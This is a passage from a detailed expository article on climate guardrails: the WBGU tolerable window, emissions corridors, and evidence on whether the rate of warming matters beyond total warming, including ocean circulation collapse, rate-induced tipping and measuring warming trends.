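where $C$ is the concentration of carbon dioxide, $C_1$ and $T_1$ are the pre-industrial concentration and temperature (290 parts per million and 14.6°C), $\mu$ is 0.087°C per year and $\alpha$ is 0.017 per year. Extra carbon dioxide pushes the temperature up, and the push weakens as the Earth warms. The concentration follows

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = \beta E + BF - \sigma\,(C - C_1)$$

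where $E$ is annual emissions and $F$ is everything emitted so far. The last term removes carbon dioxide from the air, mainly into the ocean, and the middle one limits how much the ocean can take up in the end.

For any given temperature, the first equation converts a limit on the warming rate into a limit on concentration. In 1995, when the actual concentration was 360 parts per million, a limit of 0.2°C per decade corresponded to about 418 parts per million. The concentration limit rises as the world warms, reaching about 444 parts per million at 1°C above pre-industrial temperature, because a warmer Earth loses more heat and needs a higher concentration to keep warming at the same rate.

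The 2°C limit determines total allowed emissions, regardless of the rate limit. For the temperature to stabilize at that limit, the carbon dioxide concentration has to stabilize at 429 parts per million, which allows 1,975 billion tonnes of carbon over all time. People had emitted 426 billion tonnes by 1995, so about 1,550 billion remained. Emissions eventually have to fall to zero, because in this model any lasting emissions would push the temperature past the limit.

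Petschel-Held and colleagues then calculated the most carbon people could emit by any given date without leaving the window. The mathematical solution is unrealistic. People would emit 125 billion tonnes at once, about 16 years' worth of emissions, to raise the warming rate immediately to 0.2°C per decade, and would then follow the edge of the window. In 2011, when the permitted rate begins to shrink, emissions would have to fall by a quarter within a year. The researchers note that this solution is correct for the problem as stated, and that excluding it requires further constraints.

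WBGU recommended a path that reduced emissions gradually. After a transition of about five years, global emissions would fall by just under 1% a year until 2155 and by about 0.25% a year after that. The council compared this with letting emissions grow as usual for as long as possible. The climate would then reach the edge of the window in less than 30 years, and emissions would have to fall by about 40% within a few years. Over two centuries, the late start would allow 820 billion tonnes of carbon, only 2% more than the 802 billion allowed by the early start.

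These allowances were too high in one respect, because the model covered only carbon dioxide. WBGU (1997) concluded that its recommended path would stay within the guardrails only if the cuts applied to more than carbon dioxide.

### Emissions corridors and the speed of cuts

Negotiators can learn little from a single path about how much choice they have, so Petschel-Held and colleagues also calculated a corridor, the range of emissions possible in each year on some path that stays within the window. They had to limit how fast emissions could change, because otherwise the corridor would include cuts too sudden for any economy to make.

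They capped emission cuts at 2% a year, and stressed that the figure was only illustrative. Under this cap, emissions could grow as usual for at most 15 years after 1995, then would have to fall by 2% every year for a long time. If countries began to change course at once, the shift from growth to steady cuts could take up to 30 years. If the world started immediately, the slowest permissible cuts were 0.7% a year.

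No permissible path existed with a limit of 0.1°C per decade and the same 2% cap. Running the model's equations forward shows why. In 1995 the stricter limit corresponded to about 373 parts per million (ppm), only 13 ppm above the actual concentration, which was rising by nearly 3 ppm a year in the model. Even if emissions had fallen by 2% a year from 1995, warming would have passed 0.1°C per decade by about 2002. With cuts of 4% a year, the warming rate would have peaked just above the limit.

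By the mid-1990s, the AGGG's figure of 0.1°C per decade could be met in this model only if emissions fell at a speed that most analysts thought impossible or nearly so. The figure could still be right about forests, but a guardrail that every available path crosses can't help anyone choose between paths. This may be one reason the council's higher figure suited the method better.

The emissions corridor in the IPCC's 2001 account assumes that cuts of more than 4% a year would be too painful economically. It also uses a fuller model that includes methane, other gases and aerosols. If emissions follow the top of this corridor for the first few decades, they must then turn sharply and fall by 4% a year for many decades. If the world followed the IPCC's baseline scenario until 2010, the corridor narrowed, and lasting cuts of 3 to 4% a year became much more likely. A path can stay inside a corridor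 every year and still break a guardrail, because high emissions early on are permissible only if low emissions follow.

### The Dutch safe landing analysis

Dutch researchers had meanwhile developed a similar method from the IMAGE model. *Emission scenarios and global climate protection* (Alcamo and Kreileman, 1996) introduced "safe emission corridors", the range of near-term emissions compatible with chosen climate goals. *The Safe Landing Analysis* (Kreileman and Berk, 1997) described a tool meant to make the idea usable in negotiations. It replaced the full model with statistical relationships fitted to the model's results. Users could choose limits for the period up to 2100 and a maximum speed of emission cuts, then read off the emissions allowed in 2010.

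The IPCC lists three sets of criteria for a safe landing exercise that used several models.

| Criterion | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming since 1990 | 1.0°C | 1.5°C | 2.0°C |
| Warming per decade | 0.10°C | 0.15°C | 0.20°C |
| Sea-level rise, 1990 to 2100 | 20 cm | 30 cm | 40 cm |
| Sea-level rise per decade | 2 cm | 3 cm | 4 cm |
| Fastest emission cuts per year | 2% | 3% | 4% |

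The resulting range of allowed emissions for 2010 was 7.6 to 11.9 billion tonnes of carbon equivalent, or from 22% below to 21% above the 1990 level of about 9.8 billion. Whether emissions had to fall by 2010 therefore depended on which criteria negotiators thought reasonable.

In every column, the limit on the total is ten times the limit per decade, for both warming and sea-level rise. Over the 11 decades from 1990 to 2100, steady warming at the rate limit would slightly exceed the total. Among paths that met the limit on the total, the rate limit therefore excluded only those that warmed faster than the limit in some decades and slower in others. Moving from one column to another changed both limits together, so the rate limit did not reflect a separate judgment about how much speed matters. The low column combines 0.1°C per decade with emission cuts of at most 2% a year, the same pair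 for which Petschel-Held and colleagues found no path in their simpler model.

### Objections to the window

The American researcher Hadi Dowlatabadi objected in 1998 that such windows are hard to define because natural variability alone might break the limits. A strong El Niño can warm the world by more than 0.02°C, a full year's allowance, within months. Petschel-Held and colleagues replied that guardrails should use quantities that vary little or should limit the probability of harm, as Dutch law does by protecting citizens from a once-in-a-century flood but not from every possible flood. They also pointed out that their model produces a smooth trend, around which the real climate would fluctuate. This answers the objection in principle, but they conceded that temperature and its rate of change were of limited use by their own standard. WBGU later decided to average over several decades,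 which reduced the problem but meant that a breach of the limit would be detected late.

The temperature bounds are also open to criticism, because a range of past temperatures shows what ecosystems have lived through, not what people or present-day forests can tolerate. The window's lower edge is 9.9°C, colder than the last ice age, so by the council's definition a return of the ice sheets to northern Europe would be tolerable if it happened slowly enough. Cooling was not a concern in 1995, and the upper edge is easier to defend, since the council had no example from the recent geological past of temperatures beyond it. But the half-degree margin, without which the limit on total warming would have been 1.5°C, has no geological basis. The council described it in 1995 as a way of drawing the range generously, and in 2003 as an allowance for improved adaptive capacity.

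Economists had a more basic problem with hard limits. If damage rises smoothly, warming of 0.21°C per decade is only slightly worse than 0.19°C, so it makes little sense to spend any amount to avoid the first while ignoring the second. Petschel-Held and colleagues accepted that a fixed limit fits standard economic reasoning only if damage rises extremely steeply at the limit, and that nobody could yet locate such a steep rise. They replied that people often look for an outcome that is good enough on several criteria when they can't agree on how to combine them. They also suggested that the limits could be softened, which would bring the method closer to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

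### What the limits would have cost

Yohe (1997), in *Uncertainty, short-term hedging and the tolerable window approach*, estimated the cost of staying inside the council's window and inside a wider one. Both capped warming at 0.2°C per decade. In the wider window, the allowed rate began to shrink only after a further 1.5°C of warming, and reached zero at 2.5°C above the temperature of the time. For a middling emissions scenario, staying inside the council's window cost $17.4 trillion up to 2100, in discounted 1990 dollars, compared with $2.25 trillion for the wider one.

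Yohe then assumed that governments would not learn until about 2020 which window was right or how fast emissions would otherwise grow. Aiming for the stricter window in the meantime was cheaper if its chance of being right was above roughly 11%. (The costs in his tables imply a threshold nearer 1%, which strengthens the case for early action.) A government can relax an overly strict target later at little loss, but it may face ruinous cuts if it starts too loosely. Yohe called the result startling because earlier studies of this kind had found little reason for deep near-term cuts.

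He estimated the expected cost at the break-even point at more than $21 trillion, close to world output in 1990, and described it as the price of refusing to tolerate rapid warming. He questioned whether that refusal was justified everywhere, since rich countries could protect their coasts or abandon them in an orderly way. The same money invested at 3% would yield over $650 billion a year for other purposes.

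The cap of 0.2°C per decade can't account for most of the cost, because both windows included it and one cost nearly eight times as much as the other. Without any climate policy, warming in the mid-range scenario peaked at only 0.223°C per decade, so the cap alone required a small change. The paths that stayed inside the council's window peaked at about 0.14°C per decade. That window was expensive because the permitted rate began to shrink early, and how early depended on where the council had set its limit on total warming.

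The window will probably seem reasonable to someone who accepts the council's educated guess that damage would reach 5% of world output, rather than the published estimates of 1 to 2%. Otherwise it will probably seem too strict. In 1990, 5% of world output was about $1 trillion a year, more than Yohe's cost figure of $650 billion, while 1 to 2% was $200 to $400 billion. The comparison is crude, because emission cuts prevent only part of the damage and the costs come decades before the benefits.

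### Which limit governed which decades

In Petschel-Held and colleagues' results, the parts of the window take effect one after another along the path that allows the most emissions. The date of about 2110 comes from the shrinking-rate formula, and the first row omits the impossible burst in 1995.

| Period | Limit in force | Permitted emissions (billion tonnes of carbon a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 to 2010 | Rate of 0.2°C per decade | Rising to 8.5 |
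| 2010 to about 2110 | Shrinking rate | Falling from 6.3 to 0.8 |
| After about 2110 | Total of 2°C | 2.9, then slowly falling |

(Emissions can rise again in the last period because the ocean is still absorbing carbon dioxide when the temperature reaches its limit.)

The 2°C limit set total allowed emissions at 1,550 billion tonnes, while the limits on the warming rate determined when those emissions could occur. Only about 30% could be emitted before 2050, and about 45% had to wait until after 2200. For any government planning in 1995, the rate was the limit that mattered, even though the council had much less evidence for it than for the total. The range of permissible paths was also more sensitive to the rate limit than to the cap on emission cuts, so Petschel-Held and colleagues advised negotiators to concentrate on the rate limit.

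The limits take effect in a different order if the aim is to keep costs down instead of emitting as much as possible. Warming in Yohe's paths never reached 0.2°C per decade, and total warming did not come near its limit before 2100. The paths reached the edge of the window only where the permitted rate was already shrinking. The two limits can't be separated there, because the permitted rate is calculated from the distance to 2°C.

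## Which harms depend on the speed of warming and which on the total

Suppose one world warms by 2°C in 50 years and another by 2°C in 200 years, and both then stay at that temperature. Some harms will end up the same in both worlds. Slower warming postpones those harms, but only a lower total prevents them. A rate limit gives additional protection if faster warming causes harms that slower warming to the same temperature would avoid.

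### Corals, ice sheets, forests and drains

Coral bleaching depends mostly on the total warming. Corals feed on sugars from algae that live inside them, and in a marine heatwave they expel the algae and may starve. A warmer ocean has hotter heatwaves, however slowly it warmed. According to BGR's *The Coral Reef Is The First Environment On Earth To Reach Climate 'Tipping Point'*, the Global Tipping Points Report 2025 identified warm-water reefs as the first major ecosystem to cross a tipping point, at about 1.2°C of warming. Speed may still matter somewhat, because corals can adapt. O'Neill and Oppenheimer (2004), in *Climate change impacts are sensitive to the concentration stabilization path*, write that the extent of adaptation is uncertain and probably depends on the rate of warming.

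The eventual loss of an ice sheet depends almost entirely on total warming, because ice sheets melt so slowly. O'Neill and Oppenheimer cite a model in which Greenland loses all its ice over thousands of years once the local temperature rises more than 3°C. On that timescale it hardly matters whether the warming took 50 years or 200. If ice sheets can also break up by faster mechanisms, a temporary peak in temperature could do lasting damage, but the damage would depend on how high the peak was and how long it lasted.

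Forests are the classic case of a harm that depends on the rate of warming. But trees in the fast world have another 150 years to catch up after the warming stops, so the permanent losses are the species that die out in the meantime, such as a tree with a small range or a beetle that lives only on that tree. There is strong evidence that trees lag behind warming, but only weak evidence on how many species would die out while they catch up. The IMAGE results can't show this because they confound the rate of warming with the total.

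The cost of replacing infrastructure early is the clearest rate effect, since it follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose engineers build a drain to last 80 years and cope with a further 1°C of warming. At 0.1°C per decade, the drain wears out before warming reaches 1°C. At 0.27°C per decade, warming passes 1°C after 37 years, and the drain has to be replaced with more than half of its expected life left. But if warming stops before it reaches 1°C, the drain lasts 80 years however fast the warming was. A strict enough limit on total warming would therefore prevent this loss too.

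### Two routes to 750 parts per million

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. Warming and fresh water make surface water lighter, and if it becomes too light, it stops sinking. A shutdown could bring freezing weather to parts of Europe and droughts around the equator, according to Live Science's *The pace of climate change matters more than overall heat*.

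In 1997 Thomas Stocker and Andreas Schmittner, climate physicists at the University of Bern, used a simple ocean and atmosphere model to test whether it matters how fast carbon dioxide rises. In each 10,000-year experiment, they raised the concentration from 280 parts per million (ppm) to a chosen level and held it there.

| Final concentration | Growth per year | Duration of the rise | What happened to the circulation |
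|---|---|---|---|
| 650 ppm | 1% | 85 years | Weakened, then partly recovered |
| 650 ppm | 2% | 43 years | Collapsed |
| 750 ppm | 0.5% | 198 years | Weakened, then recovered to about 15% below its original strength |
| 750 ppm | 1% | 99 years | Collapsed |

While the circulation is running, it carries extra heat and fresh water into the deep ocean, and a slow rise gives it time to do so. In the fast runs, the surface water became too light to sink. Heat and fresh water built up at the surface and kept it light, so the collapse sustained itself.

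Halving the growth rate of carbon dioxide kept the circulation from collapsing at 750 ppm, but so did stopping at 650 ppm. Both collapses also happened far above any temperature limit then under discussion. In this model, where a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually warms the world by 3.7°C, 650 ppm means about 4.5°C of warming, and a 2°C limit would have held the concentration to roughly 410 ppm. A rate limit would therefore have been useful mainly if warming had far exceeded the temperature limit.

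### Rate-induced tipping

Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, describe rate-induced tipping as a system's failure to keep up with a stable state that is moving. The stable state never disappears, so no fixed threshold explains the shift. One of their examples needs only two equations:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (x+\lambda)^2 - \mu, \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = r$$

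Here $x$ is the state of the system, $\lambda$ is an outside condition such as temperature, $r$ is the speed at which that condition changes, and $\mu$ is a positive constant.

If $\lambda$ stays fixed, the system has a resting state at $x = -\lambda - \sqrt{\mu}$ and a point of no return at $x = -\lambda + \sqrt{\mu}$. Below the point of no return, $x$ drifts back to the resting state, while above it $x$ grows without limit, which represents a shift to a very different state. The two points are $2\sqrt{\mu}$ apart whatever the value of $\lambda$, so no level of $\lambda$ is dangerous in itself.

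When $\lambda$ rises, both points move down together and $x$ follows behind. Its position relative to them, $y = x + \lambda$, changes according to

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = y^2 - \mu + r$$

The critical rate is $\mu$. If $r$ is smaller than $\mu$, a system that starts at rest settles into a steady lag and stays safe indefinitely. If $r$ is larger, no steady lag exists, and $x$ keeps falling behind until it passes the point of no return.

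That result assumes that the change never stops. If the change stops before the system passes the point of no return, the system can still return to rest. For a system that starts at rest, solving the equation with $\mu = 1$ gives the total change needed to tip it.

| Rate of change, $r$ | Total change in $\lambda$ that tips the system |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | None, however large |
| 1.1 | 8.8 |
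| 2 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| Instantaneous | 2.0 |

Either a rate limit of 1 or a limit of 2 on the total would alone keep this system safe. People need a rate limit only if they want the total to go above 2 or can't prevent it. Similarly, in Stocker and Schmittner's results, a faster rise brings on the collapse at a lower concentration.

The critical rate is not always a sharp threshold. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* that a single critical rate exists when a system moves from one steady state to another. If the system cycles or fluctuates chaotically, as many animal populations do, the outcome may depend on its state when the change occurs. The system then has only some probability of tipping over a range of rates, and faster change is not always more dangerous.

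### What later ocean models found

Schmittner and Stocker (1999), in *The Stability of the Thermohaline Circulation in Global Warming Experiments*, extended their work to more combinations of growth rate and climate sensitivity, but still used a simplified model. A systematic test in a modern global climate model came only in 2024, with Hankel's *The effect of CO2 ramping rate*. She doubled carbon dioxide at seven rates, from 0.0625% a year (about 1,100 years to double) to 4% a year (18 years), then held it steady for more than a thousand years.

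Faster CO2 growth weakened the circulation more, although the final concentration was the same. The weakening increased little once growth exceeded about 0.5% a year, which is slightly below the present rate, so in this model a small slowdown would hardly reduce it. The circulation always recovered to its pre-industrial strength, and Hankel found no critical rate of growth that made it collapse. She suggests that a doubling of CO2 may have been too small to cause a collapse, or that the model may have only one stable state. The weakening still counts as a harm caused by speed, because it lasted for centuries.

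Hankel also questions whether Stocker and Schmittner ran their model long enough to call the collapse permanent, but they probably did, since their runs lasted 10,000 years. A better reason for doubt is that the model is simple. It treats each ocean as a single north–south slice and keeps the winds constant.

The circulation can recover even after an instantaneous rise in carbon dioxide. *Climate Response and Sensitivity* (2022) describes runs of another version of the model Hankel used, in which the circulation weakened and then gradually recovered after carbon dioxide instantly doubled or quadrupled. After an instant eightfold rise, it stayed weak until about year 2400, then recovered suddenly.

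Two studies from 2026 find rate-induced collapse. In one of them, *Rate-dependent Tipping of the AMOC under CO2 increase in an Intermediate Complexity Model* (Terpstra, Falkena and colleagues, 2026), the modelled Atlantic overturning circulation has a stable state even at 16 times the pre-industrial carbon dioxide concentration. It still collapsed when carbon dioxide grew by 2% a year, but only if the concentration reached at least seven times the pre-industrial level, or almost 2,000 ppm. This confirms that the mechanism can work, but at a concentration that any serious climate policy would rule out.

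van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, found a collapse at much lower concentrations. They raised carbon dioxide in a straight line to four times its pre-industrial level, at 0.5, 2.5 or 5 ppm a year. (The actual rise has recently averaged 2.6 ppm a year.) In the slowest run the circulation was still strong at 5.5°C of warming. In the two faster runs it began to collapse at about 2°C. Slow warming let the deep ocean become lighter along with the surface, so surface water could still sink. More evaporation and less melting sea ice also made the North Atlantic saltier.

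The result depends heavily on how much fresh water van Westen and colleagues added to the North Atlantic to correct the model, whose circulation is probably more stable than the real one. They added a constant 0.45 million cubic metres per second, close to the roughly 0.5 million at which the modelled circulation collapses without any warming. Under an intermediate emissions scenario, the circulation collapsed with this amount but recovered with only 0.18 million. Some correction is reasonable, but nobody knows how large it should be.

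They also propose replacing the warming threshold for a collapse with a warming-rate threshold, which they put at 0.29°C per decade. This figure assumes that the collapse begins at 2.5°C in 2060 and that the world is now close to 1.5°C, which gives 1°C of warming in 35 years. That is the average rate along one projected path, and it doesn't show that a slower path would be safe. In their own middle run, the collapse occurred at a lower rate. Judging by the temperatures they report for the other two runs, the middle run warmed by roughly 0.15 to 0.2°C per decade before carbon dioxide had doubled, while the slowest run warmed by about 0.04°C per decade. A critical rate for this model would lie between those rates. The AGGG's 0.1°C per decade is in that range, but no run tested it. Jenny Mecking, an oceanographer who did not take part in the study, told Live Science that the study alone was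 not enough to set bounds on the rate of carbon dioxide growth.

In the two faster runs, the circulation began to collapse at 2.02°C and 1.99°C of warming, although carbon dioxide rose twice as fast in one as in the other. At rates close to today's, the model behaves almost as if collapse depended only on total warming, with a threshold near 2°C. The circulation recovered in a low-emissions scenario that stayed below 2°C. A limit on total warming somewhat below 2°C would probably have prevented every collapse in the study, so even these results support a rate limit mainly if warming is expected to exceed 2°C.

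### Ecosystems that fail to keep up

For ecosystems, most of the evidence on rate-induced tipping comes from theory. *When very slow is too fast* (2019) analyses a standard predator-prey model in which populations can collapse even when the environment changes much more slowly than they do. Large populations of inefficient predators are especially vulnerable. But populations in the model can only grow or shrink in response, whereas real animals can also adjust their behaviour or evolve.

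*Rate-induced biosphere collapse in the Daisyworld model* (2025) reports a similar collapse on an imaginary planet whose daisies regulate its temperature. All life dies out if sunlight changes quickly enough, even though it could have survived at every fixed level of sunlight along the way. Such models show that rate-induced tipping doesn't require an unusual system, but they can't show how often it happens or at what rate of warming. In *When and why ecological systems respond to the rate*, Abbott, Heggerud and colleagues (2024) think it is likely in many ecological communities but say it remains little known in the field.

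Coastal marshes offer some of the best direct evidence that the speed of change does harm. A marsh can build up soil as the sea rises, but it drowns if the sea rises faster than the soil. *Real-world time-travel experiment shows ecosystem collapse due to anthropogenic climate change* (Li, Törnqvist and Dangendorf, 2024) examined the Gulf of Mexico coast over 13 years in which the sea rose by more than 10 mm a year, at least twice the top of the range proposed at Bellagio.

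The evidence from marshes supports a limit on sea-level rise more than a limit on warming. Because sea level lags behind temperature, marshes can still drown after warming has stopped. To protect them over centuries, governments would also have to limit total warming.

### Putting a price on speed

Economic models can include a cost for the speed of warming. Hasselmann, Hasselmann and colleagues looked for the emissions path with the lowest combined cost of climate damage and emission cuts (*Optimization of CO2 emissions using coupled integral climate response and simplified cost models*, 1996). In their model, damage depends on both the change in temperature and its rate. They kept the cost formulas simple because they thought earlier studies disagreed mainly over a few basic assumptions, including what damage depends on.

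A made-up damage function shows what a rate term does. Let the yearly damage, as a percentage of world output, be

$$D = \left(\frac{T}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{r}{0.2}\right)^2$$

where $T$ is total warming in degrees and $r$ is the rate in degrees per decade. Warming of 2°C then costs 1% of output a year, and so does a rate of 0.2°C per decade. The table adds up the damage over 200 years for two steady paths to 2°C, as a percentage of one year's output, ignoring economic growth and discounting.

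| Path to 2°C | Damage from the level | Damage from the rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years, then constant | 133 | 100 | 233 |
| 200 years | 67 | 50 | 117 |

The slower path saves 67% of a year's output even if the rate of warming does no damage, because it postpones the damage from total warming. Counting damage from the rate adds another 50%, which raises the benefit of the slower path by three quarters. If warming of 0.2°C per decade cost only a quarter of a percent a year, counting that damage would raise the benefit by less than a fifth. WBGU's educated guess for the same rate was 5%. The recommended path therefore depends on the weight given to the rate of warming, which nobody has measured.

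After year 200, both worlds continue to suffer damage of 1% a year from the level of warming and none from its rate. Over a long enough period, the rate term has little effect on how much warming to accept in the end and mainly affects how quickly to reach that level. Discounting makes the rate term relatively more important because it reduces the distant damage from a high temperature more than the earlier damage from reaching it quickly.

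In their summary, Hasselmann and colleagues stress the discount rate and the time horizon rather than the term for the rate of warming. When they discounted climate damage at normal economic rates, the recommended emissions were only slightly below business as usual, and the world eventually became very hot. With little discounting, emissions had to fall to very low levels, though the transition could take many decades or even centuries. These results are a good argument for limiting total warming and starting early, but a weak one for any particular speed. Eight years later, O'Neill and Oppenheimer complained that the damage functions in economic models still did not adequately account for the rate of warming.

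### Slow, rapid and overshooting paths

O'Neill and Oppenheimer compared different paths to the same final concentration of greenhouse gases, expressed as equivalent carbon dioxide. On the slow paths, emissions policy takes effect by about 2005 and the concentration stabilises in 2200. On the rapid paths, policy takes effect in about 2030 (2010 for the 500 ppm target, because 2030 would be too late) and the concentration stabilises by 2100. On the overshoot paths, the concentration rises to 100 ppm above the final level in 2100 and returns to that level by 2200.

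The table gives their results for a climate sensitivity of 2.5°C. The rates are medians over many emissions scenarios.

| Final concentration | Warming from 2000 to 2300 | Peak warming with overshoot | Peak rate on slow path (°C per decade) | Peak rate on rapid path (°C per decade) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ppm | 1.2°C | 1.6°C | 0.16 | About 0.2 |
| 600 ppm | 1.7°C | 2.0°C | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 700 ppm | 2.2°C | 2.4°C | 0.16 | Nearly 0.3 |

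All three paths to a given concentration have the same temperature after about 2250, but they differ widely before then. In 2100, the coolest and warmest paths to the same concentration differ by 0.5 to 1.2°C, at least as much as the long-term temperature difference between one final concentration and another.

Much of the extra harm on the overshoot paths comes from their higher peak warming. For example, O'Neill and Oppenheimer suggest that overshooting 500 ppm could increase the number of people at risk of water shortages in the 2080s about tenfold, to some 150 million. This risk is a reason to limit peak warming, however quickly it is reached.

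Comparing the slow and rapid paths is a fairer test of the rate, since neither overshoots. The rapid path to 600 ppm keeps warming above 0.2°C per decade for about 35 years, which the slow path never does. As evidence that this is harmful, O'Neill and Oppenheimer rely on Stocker and Schmittner's ocean model and the AGGG's limit of 0.1°C per decade. They add that researchers had published surprisingly few comparisons in the previous decade between the speed of warming and the speed at which ecosystems adjust. The ecological case in 2004 therefore still depended on the AGGG limit, which Oppenheimer had helped bring about in 1987.

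Their paths also show that a rate limit would have added little to a 2°C limit at the time. Including the 0.6°C of warming that WBGU counted before 2003, stabilising at 500 ppm leads to about 1.8°C of warming, and the rapid path to 500 ppm peaks at about WBGU's limit of 0.2°C per decade. The paths with rates near 0.3°C per decade all end above 2°C, so the 2°C limit already excludes them. The AGGG's stricter limit of 0.1°C per decade would have excluded every path, even the slow ones.

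A rate limit would make more difference now. Human-caused warming is 0.27°C per decade and the total is close to 1.5°C, so warming could continue at this rate for another 18 years before the total reached 2°C.

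## Measuring and controlling the rate of warming

To enforce a rate limit, governments would need to know how fast the world is warming, which is harder to measure than how much it has warmed. Global mean temperature naturally rises and falls by about 0.1°C from year to year. The main cause is El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific that heats the whole atmosphere for about a year.

Averaging removes most of this noise from a measurement of the temperature level. If the yearly fluctuations are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.1°C, a ten-year average has a standard error of about 0.03°C, small compared with a limit of 2°C. But a rate depends on how the end of the period differs from the beginning, and the trend over the same ten years has a standard error of 0.11°C per decade, which is more than the AGGG's limit on the rate.

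### How long a breach takes to show

For a straight line fitted to $n$ yearly temperatures, the standard error of the slope is

$$SE = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the yearly noise. A longer record helps in two ways, because it averages out more noise and because its ends are further apart. With $\sigma$ = 0.1°C, the formula gives these errors:

| Length of record | Standard error (°C per decade) | 95% margin (°C per decade) |
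|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.11 | ±0.22 |
| 15 years | 0.06 | ±0.12 |
| 20 years | 0.04 | ±0.08 |
| 30 years | 0.02 | ±0.04 |

If the limit is 0.1°C per decade and the true warming rate is 0.15°C, a ten-year record will show a trend below the limit about a third of the time. It will show a trend above the limit equally often when the true rate is 0.05°C.

Scientists would need 31 years of data to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the breach at the usual 5% significance level. By then the world would have warmed by about 0.45°C instead of the permitted 0.3°C. A breach would take 20 years to demonstrate at 0.2°C per decade, 14 years at 0.27°C, and almost 60 years at 0.12°C, which is just over the limit.

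These figures are optimistic, because warm years tend to follow warm years. If the correlation between one year and the next is 0.5 and halves with each additional year, the standard error is about 1.7 times as large, and the 31 years increase to about 45.

A single unusual year can also distort a short trend. Hausfather (2026), in *State of the climate*, expects the strongest El Niño on record to raise global temperature from about 1.52°C above pre-industrial levels in 2026 to about 1.7°C in 2027. If 0.2°C of the 2027 figure is temporary, that year will add 0.11°C per decade to the ten-year trend but only 0.01°C per decade to the thirty-year trend.

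Unlike the level of warming, the rate can be measured without knowing the pre-industrial temperature. Forster estimates observed warming for 2016–2025 at 1.26°C, with a range of 1.13 to 1.36°C that is partly due to poor nineteenth-century records. An error in the base period shifts the warming estimate for every later year by the same amount, so it does not affect the rate.

### The present rate

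Scientists can avoid some of the waiting by estimating the human-caused part of the warming and measuring its trend. Forster combines three methods. One compares observed temperatures with estimates of the heating and cooling effects of greenhouse gases, aerosols and natural factors, and the other two compare observed temperatures with climate model simulations. The result for 2016–2025 is 0.27°C per decade, with a likely range of 0.2 to 0.4°C. Even the bottom of that range is twice the AGGG's limit.

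The rate of human-caused warming is much steadier than the observed rate. Between 2010–2019 and 2016–2025, the observed trend fell from 0.37 to 0.30°C per decade, while the human-caused trend rose from 0.26 to 0.27°C per decade. A government that judged its policies by the observed trend would have wrongly concluded that human-caused warming had slowed substantially.

The human-caused rate is steadier, but it depends on the method. The IPCC originally put it at 0.2°C per decade for 2010–2019, with a range of 0.1 to 0.3°C. Newer methods and data give 0.26°C for the same decade, with a range of 0.2 to 0.4°C. About half of the increase comes from combining the results of the three methods differently. The original range left just enough room to argue that the world was keeping to the AGGG's limit. A treaty with a rate limit would therefore have to specify how to calculate the rate and what happens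 when scientists revise it.

### Whether warming has accelerated

From the 1970s until the early 2010s, the world warmed by a little under 0.2°C per decade. After several very hot years, scientists began to debate whether warming had sped up. In 2024 Claudie Beaulieu and colleagues tested temperatures up to 2023 and found no detectable change in the warming rate since the 1970s. In 2025 James Hansen and colleagues argued that warming had accelerated, but did not test whether the change was statistically significant.

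Foster and Rahmstorf made the strongest case for acceleration in March 2026, in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*. They took five global temperature datasets and used past correlations to subtract the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun. One test of the adjusted data compared a straight line with a curve whose slope rises steadily. The other allowed the line to bend once, at whatever date fitted best. Choosing the date freely makes it easier to find a bend by chance, so they used simulated data to set a stricter threshold for statistical significance.

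Both tests detected acceleration with more than 98% confidence in all five datasets. The acceleration began in 2013 or 2014, after which the warming rate was 0.34 to 0.42°C per decade. Without the adjustments, neither test detected acceleration with 95% confidence.

The main objection concerns those adjustments. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, calls the removal of natural variability credible but imperfect, and says the tests ignore the uncertainty it introduces. Robert Lund, a statistician who worked with Beaulieu on the 2024 study, made the same criticism to Live Science, in *'The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014'*. Hausfather told Tandon (2026), in *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study*, that removing El Niño is "more of an art than a science", and doubted that the human-caused rate was as high as 0.35°C. Michael Mann, a climate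 scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, saw no evidence of acceleration over the past ten years.

Lenssen compared simulated trends for 2000–2012 and 2013–2025 and found that the average rose from 0.18 to 0.30°C per decade, though the two sets of simulations overlapped. By the formula above, noise alone gives the difference between two 13-year trends a standard error of about 0.10°C per decade. Even if the models are exactly right, the increase of 0.12°C per decade is barely larger than this standard error, which may help explain why it is so hard to establish whether warming has accelerated.

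A second criticism is that Foster and Rahmstorf did not properly account for the correlation between one year and the next. According to *Recent Structural Breaks in Global Temperature Series* (2026), their procedure could produce bends that aren't real. The paper still reports a significant increase since 2013–2014, after reanalysing the same adjusted data with a method it describes as more robust.

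Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, shows that a test for an abrupt change in the warming rate will find one even if the rate has risen smoothly, so the date it gives may not mark any event. He tested for a smooth curve instead, and corrected for the higher chance of a false alarm from repeating the test over 432 periods with different end dates. Acceleration became detectable between mid-2023 and mid-2024 in three datasets, and never in the other two. Without the adjustments for El Niño and the sun, it was not detectable in any of the five.

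His results also show how much the estimate of the present rate depends on the choice of curve. The last row of the table comes from Foster and Rahmstorf, whose data end a year earlier.

| Shape fitted to the data since 1970 | Rate at the end of the record (°C per decade) |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.20–0.22 |
| Curve that steepens ever more slowly | 0.25–0.28 |
| Curve that steepens at a constant pace | 0.28–0.32 |
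| Curve whose shape the data determine | 0.33–0.45 |
| Line with one bend | 0.34–0.42 |

A still more recent paper, quoted by Sinclair (2026) in *Big if True*, gives a warming rate of 0.40°C per decade for 2011–2025, twice the rate for 1971–2025. The El Niño of 2015–16, which makes Sinclair wary of this figure, hardly affects the trend because it fell near the middle of the period. A better reason for caution is that the period began with cool La Niña years and ended with very hot ones. By the formula above, a 15-year trend also has a margin of error of at least ±0.12°C.

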